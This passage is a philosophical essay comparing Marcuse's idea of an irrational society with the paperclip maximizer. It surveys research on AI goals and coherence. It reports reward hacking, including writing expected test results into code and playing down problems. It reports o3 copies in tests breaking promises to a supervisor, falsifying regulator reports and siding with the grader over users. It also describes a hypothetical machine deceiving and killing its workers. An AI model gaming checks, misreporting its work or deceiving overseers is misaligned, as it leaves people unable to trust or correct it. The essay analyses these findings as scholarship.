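*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument from evolution. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values, while what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may explain why every clever animal values something, but spiders also learn what they need, and few people would want a superintelligence with a spider's values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that among competing, self-improving agents, goals that favour greater intelligence and more options have an advantage. If this process has an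 end point, its author expects it to be "neither human morality nor paperclips" but the pursuit of intelligence itself. That goal, too, would have won because it helped agents compete, without anyone having to judge it worth having.

### What would count as evidence?

Dung mentions an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because many of those scientists were Jewish and had other reasons to oppose Hitler, and all of them had human upbringings.

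Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites their consistently high moral understanding as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would misread its instructions as crudely as the machine in the factory story. This is a good objection to that story, but not to Yudkowsky's version, in which the machine understands what people want and was never trying to do it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) goes further, concluding from tests on science fiction dilemmas that general intelligence naturally brings common sense and so makes the paperclip scenario unlikely.

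The word "naturally" is doubtful. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, agree that more capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. They also found, in nine studies with 3,895 participants, that people infer morality from intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral but also more dangerous. This habit may partly explain the feeling that a very intelligent machine would recognize that making paperclips is a pointless goal.

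A proper test of Railton's hypothesis must separate the two abilities. Engineers could train two systems identically, except that only one learns to give weight to other people's interests, and then compare them on problems where nobody's interests are at stake, such as designing a pump. If the indifferent system did much worse, that would suggest ethics is part of general intelligence. If it did equally well, engineers could leave ethics out without losing any ability they had measured. Dung considers it an open question whether training towards just any goal could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. Myers and Everett say that highly capable models without safety training do not show the same moral alignment, which suggests that a good deal of ability can develop without such alignment.

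## Trained systems that score well and miss the purpose

Nobody has built a paperclip maximizer, but engineers have trained many systems that earn high scores and fail at the job the scores were supposed to measure. These systems may defeat a purpose that somebody gave them, but the evidence is more mixed on whether they are coherent enough to resemble a paperclip maximizer.

### The boat that did not finish

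OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The program learned by reinforcement learning: it tried many actions, and training made those that led to higher scores more likely. Most human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

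Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the account, say they had assumed that the score would reflect the "informal goal" of finishing the race. They wanted a program that was good at racing, and they used the score as a proxy for that. The program defeated that purpose. A critic can say so without believing in any objective end, because the purpose was the researchers' own. The critic needs to know only what they wanted and what the program did, and doesn't have to share their goal.

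Hume could agree with this criticism. The researchers falsely believed that a high score would mean a finished race, so they chose means that did not achieve their end, like the man who bought a step counter to get fit. The program made no such mistake, since its training rewarded only points. The standard behind the criticism is the researchers' own goal, which comes from outside the program.

This standard is only as good as the designers' aims. Suppose a gang trains a program to cheat pensioners out of their savings and scores it by the number of emails it sends. If the program sends a million emails to addresses that don't exist, it defeats its purpose just as the boat did, but this failure is good because the emails cheat no one.

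It can also be unclear whose purpose counts. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which gives a program points for steps towards the real goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best. If finishing earned 100 points once, and the three targets earned 10 each on every lap of the lagoon, circling would earn more by the fourth lap. The makers of the game, however, probably wanted to entertain people, and a child could spend an afternoon circling the lagoon without defeating that purpose. This is still a smaller difficulty than Marcuse had with the apparatus, because one could ask Clark and Amodei what they intended, whereas it was hard to find anyone who had meant the apparatus to create a humane existence.

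OpenAI suggested letting the program imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or working out a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Each gives the program more information about what people want from it, and none requires anyone to decide that boat races are worth winning. These fixes can also fail. A program that has learned from many racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty may apply that lesson where the consequences are much worse.

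### Cheating at the task

Researchers call this reward hacking, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) define in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task "in the intended way". The definition therefore includes the designers' purpose. They note that the documents published with recent leading models show them doing this, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the examples of writing the expected test results directly into a program and playing down problems.

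In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models played four games, each with a built-in loophole, such as a measure that only approximates the real aim. The models often learned to exploit the loophole for reward without being told to.

A trained system can score well and miss the purpose in two ways. It may have learned a trick that happens to raise its score, as the boat did, or it may represent the process that scores it and act on its estimate of what that process rewards. The second possibility matters more for the comparison with the maximizer, because it would give the system something like an aim, which it could pursue in situations where the old tricks don't work.

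### Siding with the grader

It is hard to tell from good behaviour alone what a system has learned to pursue. In one well-known experiment, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Until somebody moves the coin, this looks just like wanting the coin. Similarly, a language model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards will behave identically for as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers.)

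Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so they changed those beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed. To do this, they trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if a claim about the grader were true. Simply telling the model the claim would not have worked well, because the model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

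Some of these claims were deliberately trivial. A Python programmer can build a list with one compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a longer loop, and it seldom matters which. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

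gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

Here R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If R is 80 percent for the first copy and 30 percent for the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to contrast what the grader wants with what users want, because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, as happened in early trials.

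To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. When it set the grader against the user in the version trained to please the grader, the gap was 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and pleasing the user was the role it learned least well. That is plausible, but if so, the change in a model's gap during training is more informative than the size of the gap at any one time.

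The main experiment measured this change across four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 retrained copies of each stage to cover three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later stages had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The rise was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

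They also tested honesty, which matters more than style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then cannot finish its work without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At an early stage, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. At a late stage, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern, with a small gap early and a large one late.

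The 9 percent rate of broken promises is not very reassuring, because that copy had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished and that the grader rewards honesty. When it kept its word, it was also siding with the grader. The 87 percent is close to the late stage's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make the model dishonest. It was already breaking its promises, and it mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

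Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an example that is clear without statistics. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray text nearby indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late stage of the model understands that the user wants an odd number, but reasons that it should give an even one and answers 4.

It is uncertain how far this generalises. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed attempt on a different model doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking. The amount of reward-seeking also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two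 models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

### How a habit spreads that nobody rewards

The developers of o3 presumably never meant to reward it for siding with the grader against them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make a trait like this more common and presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring them.

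*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight. Bars denote averages, Δ denotes change, and the covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than others.

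For example, a model answers mathematical questions and includes a table in half of its answers. The answers with tables are right 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. Every answer starts with a weight of 1, and training doubles the weight of the right ones. Answers with tables then have an average weight of 1.6 and the others 1.4, so the share with tables rises from 50 percent to 1.6 out of 3, or about 53 percent. The equation gives the same rise, 0.05 divided by 1.5. Tables became more common because they tended to appear in right answers, although nobody rewarded tables themselves, and many more rounds of training could make them very common.

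In the study's simplest test, reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked both changes very well. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

Reward-seeking may beat narrower tricks partly because working out what the grader checks helps in almost any task that has a grader, while circling a lagoon earns reward in only one game. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. If this is right, developers face a tradeoff, because diverse training is also an obvious way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

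### Do models have consistent preferences?

A system, such as a broken clock, can fail to serve its designers' purpose without having a coherent aim of its own. The paperclip maximizer is a coherent agent because a single ranking of outcomes governs all its choices, so researchers have looked for such rankings in language models.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". It asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, and presented the options in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first one would cancel out.

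Then they took the outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles like the one in the board of directors' votes. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the answers. Because models do not always answer the same question in the same way, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is:

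P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot's average is one unit higher than the property's and each variance is one half, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. This kind of function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as an expected utility maximizer would.

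These results are striking for systems that many people expected only to repeat other people's opinions. But the models had to answer "A" or "B". Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also have had to pick one, and the experimenters might have concluded that she ranked one above the other. The experimenters treat confident answers as a sign of complete preferences, which is reasonable but indirect.

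The models were also only describing preferences. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but a maximizer would pick the best option much more consistently.

One of the paper's most disturbing results also complicates the claim of coherence. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, the same model may answer that it has no such preference. Its answers to one kind of question can therefore be highly consistent with each other but contradict its answers to another kind.

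Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Bostrom would expect this of an agent that protects its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence through mistakes. If a model keeps failing in the same way, it might be pursuing the wrong goal. If it fails differently each time, it is harder to say that it is pursuing anything. They split a model's error into these two parts:

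error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 12 every time. It is always 2 too high, so its mean squared error is 4, all of it from bias. Another model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average is right, but each answer is off by 2, so its mean squared error is also 4, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

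The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question also varied more than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate, so the pattern is not due only to models reasoning longer about hard questions.

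Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a bad goal.

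Several replies dispute this. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. This seems right. A perfectly coherent student may guess differently each time because he doesn't know the answer, and a muddled one may repeat the same false date for years because he believes it, though neither has a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that it groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

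Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the distance between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the designers intended. They chose tasks with correct answers, for which they believed the second distance was negligible. In the boat race, nearly all the error was of the second kind, because the program did very well on its training objective but the objective was wrong. The researchers worry that when designers specify an objective badly, this second kind will make up most of the error as more capable models eliminate the rest.

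These models all date from 2025, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Redwood Research describes current systems' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly looks driven by motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation.

### How close is this to one goal?

The boat program came close to pursuing a single goal, but it could act only inside its game and could not reason about being switched off. Language models can reason about far more of the world, but their goals seem more varied and less steady. Even late-stage o3 favored the grader much more clearly on some tasks than on others.

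Pleasing the grader is also a peculiar goal, because different graders reward different things. A model that pursued nothing else might write code with comprehensions for one grader and loops for another, and keep its promises only for some graders. Anyone who didn't know about the graders would think it erratic, so a reward-seeking model could be more coherent than it looks. But Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot establish that approval is a model's final goal, because it gives the same result when a model seeks approval as a means to something else.

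A paperclip maximizer would keep making paperclips whether or not anyone was scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, a reward-seeking model has no approval to pursue, and its past behaviour under a grader is a poor guide to what it will do.

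## Is the paperclip maximizer irrational in Marcuse's sense?

Several writers have compared modern society to the paperclip maximizer. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the real danger to civilisation is runaway capitalism, not AI. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to him, accepts that capitalism and the paperclip maximizer both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. It adds that one could say much the same of evolution and reproductive fitness, or of politics and winning elections. A blog post, *ai and capitalism* (2017), calls AI and capitalism two offshoots of "systematized instrumental rationality", a phrase close to Marcuse's own language.

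This likeness does not show that the same thing is wrong with both. Sunburn and fever both make a person hot, but they need different treatment. The four questions bring out some differences between the cases:

| Case | Are the means effective? | Are the aims consistent? | Does the whole defeat a purpose of its own? | Is the end worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcuse's affluent society | Yes | Only partly | Yes, where people want safety; less clearly where they want cars | Not if the end is growth and military strength, in Marcuse's view |
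| Weber's businessman, if he wants only growth | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| The man who ignores future Tuesdays | Yes | Yes, until Tuesday | Perhaps, since he minds the pain when it comes | Parfit thinks not |
| The boat program | Yes, for scoring points | Nearly | Its designers' purpose, but not its own | Nobody wanted endless circling |
| The paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly anyone thinks so |

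### Who suffers from it?

In chapter 9 of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse describes the subway in the evening rush hour. He sees tired faces, hatred and anger, and feels that someone might draw a knife at any moment. A couple of hours later the same people, washed and dressed, may be happy and tender, though he expects most of them to have "some awful togetherness or aloneness at home". The work that wears these passengers out also keeps the society going. When Marcuse calls the society irrational as a whole, he partly means that it works badly for the people who make it up.

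The maximizer also has parts, such as factories, mining machines and perhaps copies of its own program. If none of them can feel anything, nothing goes badly for a mining machine that ends up as paperclips. (A maximizer that ran on the labour of miserable digital workers would be a different case, and much more like the subway.)

Marcuse might reply that the whole should include humanity. He judges a society by its victims as well as its comfortable members. He says that an established society protects human life except for outcasts, enemy aliens and its other victims, and he hopes that technology will become an enterprise "of mankind". A whole that contained both the machine and the people it kills would thwart nearly all its human members.

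It would be an odd kind of whole, however. It makes sense to call the two governments in the arms race irrational together, because both would have preferred that neither had armed.

When the maximizer turns the planet into paperclips, it produces the outcome it wants most and people want least. No other outcome would be better for both, so this looks like a conflict of interests. One could describe a family and the burglar who robs them as a single irrational whole, but the family would call it theft.

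Both people and the machine would lose if people could fight back and a war destroyed half the machine's factories and most of the world's cities. A treaty that left people the earth and gave the machine the asteroids might suit both sides better, and then a war would be irrational in much the same way as the arms race. But this is a criticism of the war, not of the machine's goal. It would no longer apply if the machine found a way to win in an afternoon, though the resulting universe of paperclips would be no better.

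### What better world is it missing?

Marcuse judges a society by comparing it with what it could become. He writes that an established rationality becomes irrational when "the potentialities of the system have outgrown its institutions". This comparison rests on a theory of concepts. A country may be free in the sense that its people have certain liberties, but the concept of freedom also covers all the liberty they have not yet attained. Similarly, the concept of man refers to fully developed human faculties, not just the faculties people happen to use. Anyone who understands such a concept can see a gap between what exists and what could exist.

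The maximizer's potential can outgrow its institutions too. If it has built a million factories and then invents a process that makes twice as many clips from the same steel, it scraps the old factories because they now limit its output. A critic who pointed out the waste would only be giving it useful advice. In Marcuse's society, by contrast, powerful interests and comfortable habits keep the outdated arrangement in place. If the maximizer is already making as many clips as it can, no alternative would serve its goal better.

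The maximizer has an enormous alternative by Marcuse's standard of pacification, since a machine that can rearrange a solar system could presumably also cure diseases and abolish drudgery. Marcuse wants to judge a society by its "used and unused or abused capabilities for improving the human condition", and the maximizer would be the worst case imaginable by that measure.

But an unused capability is a fault only if there is a reason to use it. A chess champion might have made a good surgeon, but that alone is not a criticism of the champion. Marcuse seems to see the difficulty, because he also requires that a proposed change be "the real need of the underlying population". The people the maximizer is about to kill certainly need it to change, but their need doesn't influence its decisions and will end when they die.

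### Is anyone making a mistake?

The society Marcuse describes depends partly on people misunderstanding it. He says that people accept their repressive needs "in ignorance and defeat", and he thinks "not even a catastrophe" would bring about change unless they first saw the facts of their lives as products of how their society works. Knowledge therefore threatens that society. For example, a driver who understood why his car wears out so quickly might begin to question other things he had put up with.

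The maximizer does not depend on this kind of ignorance. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a highly intelligent system will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". It could read all of Marcuse's books, work out more exactly than he did how much toil and misery people could avoid, and use the results to predict who would resist it. It could do all this without holding a false belief about whether paperclips are worthwhile.

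For a while, however, the maximizer might need other people to be mistaken.

### A comfortable paperclip town

A maximizer that cannot yet make robots good enough to run its factories might employ people while it designs their replacements without their knowledge. It would pay them well and provide excellent television, including films that present paperclips as good for family life. The workers would be proud of their output, and most would say that life has never been better. They would work forty-five hours a week, although they could produce everything they need in fifteen.

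Marcuse's account fits this town very well. The arrangement thwarts its members' needs, they could have a better life, and they are mistaken about their own interests. Their work is also helping to cause their deaths. A critic could make this case to them by appealing only to their wish to live, and if enough of them believed her, they could stop work. The concept explains how people can act sensibly every day within an arrangement that will destroy them. It also gives the critic a reason to examine the whole arrangement, since she would find little wrong with any one shift at the factory.

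Once the robots are ready, the machine kills the workers. With the workers dead, nobody works needlessly or holds false beliefs about paperclips, and the factories run better than before. The conditions that made Marcuse's description fit are all gone, although almost anyone would say that things have become much worse.

Marcuse can still say that the town was irrational and that its people helped build the machine that killed them. But this does not explain what is wrong with the paperclips the machine is still making a million years later. Anyone who thinks they are wrong, apart from how the machine got started, needs a view about what is worth having.

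### An apparatus that never had a humane purpose

Marcuse's charge that the apparatus defeats its own purpose may apply to the people who built the maximizer, just as the boat program defeated its designers' purpose. The maximizer itself never had a humane purpose to defeat, so the charge does not apply to it.

That leaves Marcuse's remark that the rationality of an apparatus without such a purpose is "even more suspect". The remark assumes that some end is worth having regardless of what the apparatus is for. When Marcuse criticized the affluent society, he could at least point to the people living in it and their wish to stay alive, but there are no people in a universe that contains only paperclips and the machines that make them.

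A passage in chapter 1 seems to give Marcuse another way to find a humane purpose in the machine. He imagines a society in which machines satisfy people's vital needs and people are free to live lives of their own, and he calls this the "end" of technological rationality. If technological rationality has that end wherever it occurs, then a machine that exemplifies it perfectly but kills everybody acts contrary to its own nature.

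Marcuse puts "end" in inverted commas, apparently out of caution, and he needs to be cautious. People invented many of their machines to save themselves work, so it's fair to say that freedom from drudgery was among their purposes. The maximizer uses similar techniques without sharing that purpose. A pharmacist may feel that a poisoner has abused what she taught him, but he isn't failing at what he set out to do.

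### Does the machine misuse reason or lack it?

Marcuse could instead argue that the maximizer has no reason at all, and so cannot be using it badly. He believes that the concept of reason originates in a value judgment, and he quotes Whitehead in support. Whitehead also calls reason the "direction of the attack on the environment", by which he means an attack that serves living well. The maximizer directs its attack very effectively, but it preserves itself only to make more paperclips.

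Marcuse also quotes the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that people free themselves from serving the purposes of a larger whole by learning to create purposes and to organise a whole that they themselves judge. The maximizer organises a great deal but never judges its purpose in this way. Müller and Cannon found that instrumental intelligence lacks something similar.

Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, draws on Marcuse's former teacher, Martin Heidegger, to reach a related conclusion. Heidegger thought that modern technology leads people to see everything as "standing reserve", a stock of material to be used. Hecker considers the paperclip maximizer perhaps the best possible illustration of Heidegger's fears, and calls it a "mindless optimisation process" that embodies calculative thinking.

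Hecker also compares the machine to the atom bomb as the philosopher Günther Anders described it. Anders wrote that if the bomb could speak, it would say "It's all the same", because it treats a human being, a loaf of bread and a forest alike, as things that radiation can poison. Hecker finds the same thought in Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

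This vivid comparison leaves out much of what makes the maximizer dangerous. A bomb destroys a chemist and her breakfast in the same way, but the maximizer would know that the chemist might sabotage a factory, and that she loves her children and would do almost anything to protect them. Hecker argues that before engineers can give an AI human values, they must teach it to pick out human beings from a mass of data. This is a real task, but completing it would not change the maximizer's goal, just as seeing a forest as a forest, and even finding it beautiful, need not stop a person from cutting it down.

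If the claim that the maximizer lacks reason is a finding, we should learn something new from it. An optician who finds that an electrician is colour-blind can predict that he will confuse certain wires. From the claim about the maximizer, it seems we can predict only that it will pursue paperclips and never ask whether they are worth having, which was already part of its description. The claim would be a finding if an agent had to care about life to think well about other things, as Railton suspects, but Marcuse doesn't argue for that.

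Marcuse also weakens his position by calling it "perfectly logical" to reject the judgment that human life is worth living. If he is right, a being that rejects it can still reason without contradiction, and can presumably still do chemistry. Marcuse could answer that reason is more than logic, and that such a being has given up reason in the full sense even though it has not contradicted itself. This is a fair way to use the word. But if the maximizer is not engaged in what Marcuse calls reason, it cannot be reasoning badly in his sense, just as a farmer who blows a trumpet to frighten crows is not playing music out of tune.

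So "lacks reason" looks more like a choice of words, though it may be a good one. Horkheimer argued that people once expected reason to supply norms to which everyone was accountable, and Marcuse uses the word with that expectation. His usage would be a useful warning to a government that thought a very intelligent machine must know best and was tempted to adopt whatever goals it recommended. The warning applies even if nobody can prove which goals are right, because a machine's skill in reaching goals is no evidence that it chooses good ones.

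The usage does not show that there are objective ends for the machine to miss. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would notice, and did not ask what a giant insect finds attractive. A critic who calls a universe of paperclips senseless may be making the same mistake about worth. To show that she is not, she has to give a reason why misery is bad that does not depend on who is judging it.

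In *Critical Theory*, the philosopher Cohen reads Marcuse in a way that avoids this burden. He says that Marcuse regarded the great ends of the German philosophers, such as peace and freedom, as "philosophic formulations of ordinary human hopes", and that sympathy with humanity's quest moved him more than any certainty about how history would end. If Cohen is right, Marcuse was well placed to criticise a human society, whose members have those hopes and can recognise them in his description. The maximizer has no such hopes, so Cohen's reading makes the charge against the society easier to defend but gives Marcuse no comparable charge against the machine.

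### Does AI risk theory deny objective ends?

Gabriel and Ghazavi place Bostrom closer to Hume than to Parfit and the philosopher Peter Singer, who hope that people may gain moral insight from their capacity for instrumental reason. Bostrom's thesis concerns only whether skill in choosing means leads an agent to discover and follow ends that are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants. It leaves open whether such ends exist, so the comparison with Hume does not show that AI risk theory has taken his side against Marcuse.

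Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* states the orthogonality thesis in terms that Horkheimer might have used, as the claim that instrumental and objective rationality "are not intrinsically united". Someone could accept this and still believe in objective rationality, just as someone can say that strength and kindness do not always go together without denying that kindness exists.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* leans more towards Hume and cites him in support, but it claims only that a highly intelligent system will not necessarily "realize" that making paperclips is dumb. That word suggests the goal is in fact dumb, since people usually realise only things that are true. One verb is weak evidence, but the argument in that passage works equally well if the goal really is dumb. Some writers go further, such as Yudkowsky and Soares in their story about the birds, but they don't need that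 view to predict what the machine would do.

The study of existential risk requires some judgment about ends. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of its potential for "desirable" development, and somebody has to judge what is desirable. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, thinks Bostrom does so in a way that overlooks actual people. Højme objects to Bostrom's rule that humanity should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids such a catastrophe, and to the argument, which Bostrom takes from Parfit, that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone.

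Højme draws on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), in which Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno argued that Enlightenment thought set out to dispel myths but became a myth itself when it tolerated nothing outside its own categories. In Højme's view, "Earth-originating intelligent life" is such a category. He imagines that an asteroid will hit the earth in six months and that the only escape is by spacecraft. He thinks most of the seats would go to people with wealth, power or connections, and he asks whose survival we are talking about.

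Højme is probably right about the seats, and Marcuse, who asked "Needed by whom?" about social change, would have approved of his question. But his objection is weaker against the paperclip maximizer, which would leave no survivors. Concern for the people now alive and concern for the survival of the species both count against building it. His objection also depends on a universal value, because he can object on behalf of those left behind only if their lives matter as much as the passengers' lives.

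On this point Marcuse is closer to Bostrom than to Højme, since Marcuse's standard covers everybody. Bostrom is more concerned than Marcuse with the very distant future, and much less with who has power now. But both hope humanity will realise its possibilities, and neither's main argument depends on proving that this is an objective end.

None of these authors directly compares Marcuse's irrational society with the paperclip maximizer. Højme discusses neither Marcuse nor the maximizer, and Hecker approaches the maximizer through Heidegger, Anders and Hannah Arendt. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* criticizes writers on existential risk for never discussing what "existential" means, despite a long tradition of existential philosophy. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* brings Marcuse into a debate about AI, but uses him to argue that technology is not neutral.

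### A verdict that may change no prediction

Even if Marcuse is right, and a universe of paperclips is objectively not worth having, someone forecasting the machine's behaviour might not need to know this. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers were able to give it a stable goal, forecasters can ask them what that goal is. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Even if its goal is unknown, forecasters can predict that it will seek some of the means that are useful for almost any goal.

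None of the three includes the worth of the goal. An engineer who knows that the machine maximizes paperclips can predict that it will try to get steel, and knowing that paperclips are worthless would not improve her prediction. The same is true of the copied brain. A person can lose heart if he believes his work is pointless, but the belief has this effect whether or not it is true. To predict what the copy will do, one needs to know what it is likely to believe and how such beliefs affect it.

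Whether the maximizer is irrational in Marcuse's sense would matter for predicting its behavior if intelligent agents tended to discover which ends are right and to be motivated by them. Parfit and Singer hope for something like this, and Häggström's Tall Order sets out what it would require. Marcuse gives little support to that hope, since he thought highly capable people could live comfortably in an irrational society and defend it with good arguments for the foreseeable future.

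Judging the paperclip maximizer irrational can guide the people who might build it, even though the judgement doesn't help predict what the machine will do. Similarly, a forecaster can predict a flood without judging whether floods are bad, but a town builds a dyke because its people think they are. Bostrom allows that questions about whether a machine's behaviour is rational or moral "can be important in various ways".

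Marcuse hoped that calling his society irrational would help change it. He wrote that the values attached to a better alternative become facts when people put them into practice, and some of his readers in the 1960s tried to do so. A society can change when enough of its members come to think it irrational. The maximizer could read the same book and predict what those readers would do next, but it would use the prediction to make more paperclips, not to reconsider its goal.
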